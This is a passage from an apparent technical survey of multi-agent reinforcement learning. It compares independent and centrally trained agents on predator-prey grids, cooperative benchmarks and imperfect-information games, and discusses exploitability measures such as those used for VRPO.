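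Central learning did worse as both predator and prey. Its predators took up to 18 steps longer to capture prey, and its prey survived up to 24 fewer steps. On the small grid, five times more training roughly doubled the gap between the methods when each played against itself. At equal speed on that grid, the gap came from learning from the team's summed reward, which made episodes 3.3 steps longer, and learning a joint table, which added another 4.3.

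The central learners in these pairings average the joint table over the partner's possible actions. In one setting on the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, predators that instead took the best joint action in the table needed 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. On the larger grid, with the same change, they needed 6% to 15% more steps. In at least 80% of the states they visited, they had never tried the joint action with the highest value, so they were mostly relying on untested estimates.

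Results on the larger grid also show that such comparisons can depend on how each method breaks ties between equally good actions. In the usual code, independent Q-learning takes the first one in the list, while central Q-learning picks at random. When each method played against itself with these defaults, independent learners had shorter episodes in five of the six settings. When both broke ties at random, central learners had shorter episodes in five. Even then, central predators were slower than independent ones to catch either kind of prey. Their episodes were short because central prey were easier to catch.

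Even if pooled and independent training earn the same team reward, the agents may not have learned to coordinate equally well. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses a test in which agents choose tasks on a map. If several choose the same task, the closest keeps it and the others lose a turn. Across several kinds of learning method, policies with nearly identical returns coordinated in substantially different ways. Penalising agents for choosing the same task changed their behaviour but hardly changed the return.

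When agents' interests partly conflict, whether central training gives better results depends on the game. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares 16 algorithms, seven of them independent. Independent learners matched or beat centrally trained ones in games that reward lasting reciprocity, but centrally trained learners did better in games about coordination or free-riding. The proposed explanation is that central training destabilises the reciprocal arrangements that independent learners find gradually from their own rewards.

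### What "independent" meant

Few of the experiments use learners that are independent by the theorems' strict definition, under which each agent uses only its own observations, actions and rewards. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) does, and gives every agent its own policy, value function and reward.

| Study | Networks or tables of the "independent" agents | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Shared by all agents | Common |
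| Yu and colleagues | Shared by all agents, except in one task with different roles | Common |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Shared in the main results, separate in a second set | Common |
| Lyu and colleagues (2021) | Separate | Common |
| *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* | Separate | Each agent's own |
| *Coopetition-Gym v1* | Separate | Each agent's own |
| *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* | Separate | Each agent's own |

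Agents that share a network train it on data from all of them. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing a network raised average returns in every environment except the one-state games. These average differences weren't clearly significant, but several individual differences were. The gains were largest where rewards were rarest, such as on large grids with few agents.

A shared network also needs a way to tell the agents apart. In the first section's game of being different, two agents that use the same network and receive the same input both play 1 with the same probability $p$, so their choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. If the network also receives each agent's number, it can learn to play 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, so that they earn 1 every time. Papoudakis and colleagues add such a number to the input. Assigning these numbers gives the agents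 a small amount of coordination before they start.

A common reward gives every agent some information about what the others did. A warehouse robot that earns a point when a teammate delivers a shelf across the building gets a signal its own sensors couldn't provide. This may not help, because the robot can't tell whose action earned the point. In the predator study, the summed reward by itself made episodes longer on the small grid.

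The training schedule is a third form of coordination. PPO methods typically keep all policies fixed while collecting a batch of episodes, then update every agent. Each batch is therefore evidence of how well an agent's actions work with one fixed set of partners. Robots from different companies that updated on their own schedules would not have this advantage.

Even a default in the code can make agents look coordinated. In the predator study, the first action in the list was a move to the right, so agents that broke ties by taking the first action tended to move the same way. This didn't make the predators hunt better as a pair.

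The 2020 and 2021 StarCraft results compare agents that share weights, rewards and a schedule with agents that also share a critic's input, so they don't show that agents can do without pooled information.

### Team reward and distance from equilibrium

The hardness theorems concern finding policies from which no agent can gain by deviating, and a team's reward doesn't measure whether an agent could gain that way. Papoudakis and colleagues included a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. Two combinations give a reward of 10, and both agents choosing the middle action gives 2. Two other combinations give a penalty, which ranged from 0 to −100, and the rest give 0.

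Without a penalty, all nine algorithms earned 250 over 25 rounds, the highest possible total, except one that fell 0.02 short. With a penalty of −25 or worse, all nine earned about 50, or 2 per round, which is the reward when both agents play the middle action. That pair of actions is an exact Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches on its own gets 0. If agent 1 instead always plays its part of a combination that pays 10, and agent 2 plays its part 90% of the time and the middle action otherwise, they earn 9 per round on average. Agent 2 could gain 1 by always playing its part, so this team is further from an equilibrium, although it earns far more.

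Cooperative tasks also avoid the computation that the PPAD results show to be hard, because with a common reward and a visible state the solver only has to take a maximum. StarCraft battles are cooperative too, because the opponent doesn't learn. Partial observability makes the best joint policy very hard to find, but the benchmarks compare methods with each other. The best possible score is usually unknown, so a 90% win rate may be close to it or well below it.

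Worst-case theorems are also difficult to test with benchmarks, because the hard games may not be among the 25 chosen. When a method fails, bad settings are as plausible a cause as the hardness of the game. The benchmark results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

### Exploitability in competitive games

A few studies measure the gain from deviating directly. In a competitive game with $n$ players, Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, define exploitability as the average gain available to a player:

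$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi}\Big).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. To compute it, a program holds the other players' policies fixed and searches the whole game for the best response. This is possible only if the game is small enough to list every situation a player can tell apart. The three games Fan and Farina used have between 23 million and 52 million such situations. One is a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks and lose a turn if they choose an occupied square. The others are a hidden version of the board game Hex and a bluffing game with dice.

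*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 7,000 training runs, with exact exploitability measured in five large games. Methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps regret low separately in each situation, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The double-oracle family includes PSRO, which had no advantage over training agents against each other's current policies when neural networks approximated its best responses.

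Fan and Farina's own method, VRPO, does pool information, and its critic learns something different from MAPPO's. PPO usually estimates how good an action was by adding up the critic's errors over the rest of the episode. In matching pennies, player 1 picks heads or tails, and player 2 then picks without seeing the choice. Player 1 earns 1 if they match and −1 if not. If player 2 picks heads and tails equally often, both of player 1's actions are worth 0. But even if the critic's value for every state is exact, the usual estimate for player 1's action is 1 or −1, depending on what player 2 picked.

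VRPO's critic estimates the value of each action in the full state, including what is hidden from the players. Once player 2 has picked heads, the critic's prediction matches the result, so there is no error to add and the estimate for player 1 stays at 0. In many single-agent problems, the noise from sampling actions fades as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, but in games with hidden information players often have to keep randomising at equilibrium, so the noise remains.

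Fan and Farina trained VRPO and four other methods, including IPPO and MAPPO, on about 4 million episodes per run, with five seeds and the same network architecture. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every other method's in all three games, and it used about 5% more computation. Since MAPPO also has a central critic, access to hidden information can't explain the whole improvement. The result is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' finding that central critics add noise, because they studied noise in the score of the current action, while VRPO removes noise that comes from later actions.

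These games still don't test the PPAD results, because they have two players and are zero-sum. Fan and Farina cite proofs that regularised policy-gradient methods reach an approximate Nash equilibrium of such games in time polynomial in the number of states. Measurements in other kinds of game are rare and mostly small, such as those by Mu and colleagues in a simulated electricity grid and by Yorulmaz and colleagues in four small games.

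When an exact best response is too hard to compute, researchers can train an approximate one. In the predator study, new prey trained for 100,000 episodes against independent predators whose policies were held fixed. With unlimited stamina on the small grid, the new prey survived 11 to 47 steps longer than the prey that had learned alongside those predators, so the original policies were not an equilibrium. In the other settings, the new prey were still improving when training stopped, so the test was inconclusive.

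Researchers usually evaluate programs for the largest games by playing them against other programs. In the card game Dou Dizhu, VRPO beat PerfectDou, a strong earlier program trained with MAPPO, by an average of 0.152 points over 100,000 deals. In two-player no-limit poker, it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Fan and Farina don't consider a decisive win. Such matches reveal only the weaknesses that the chosen opponents exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always picks paper beats one who always picks rock, but would lose every game to one who always picks scissors.
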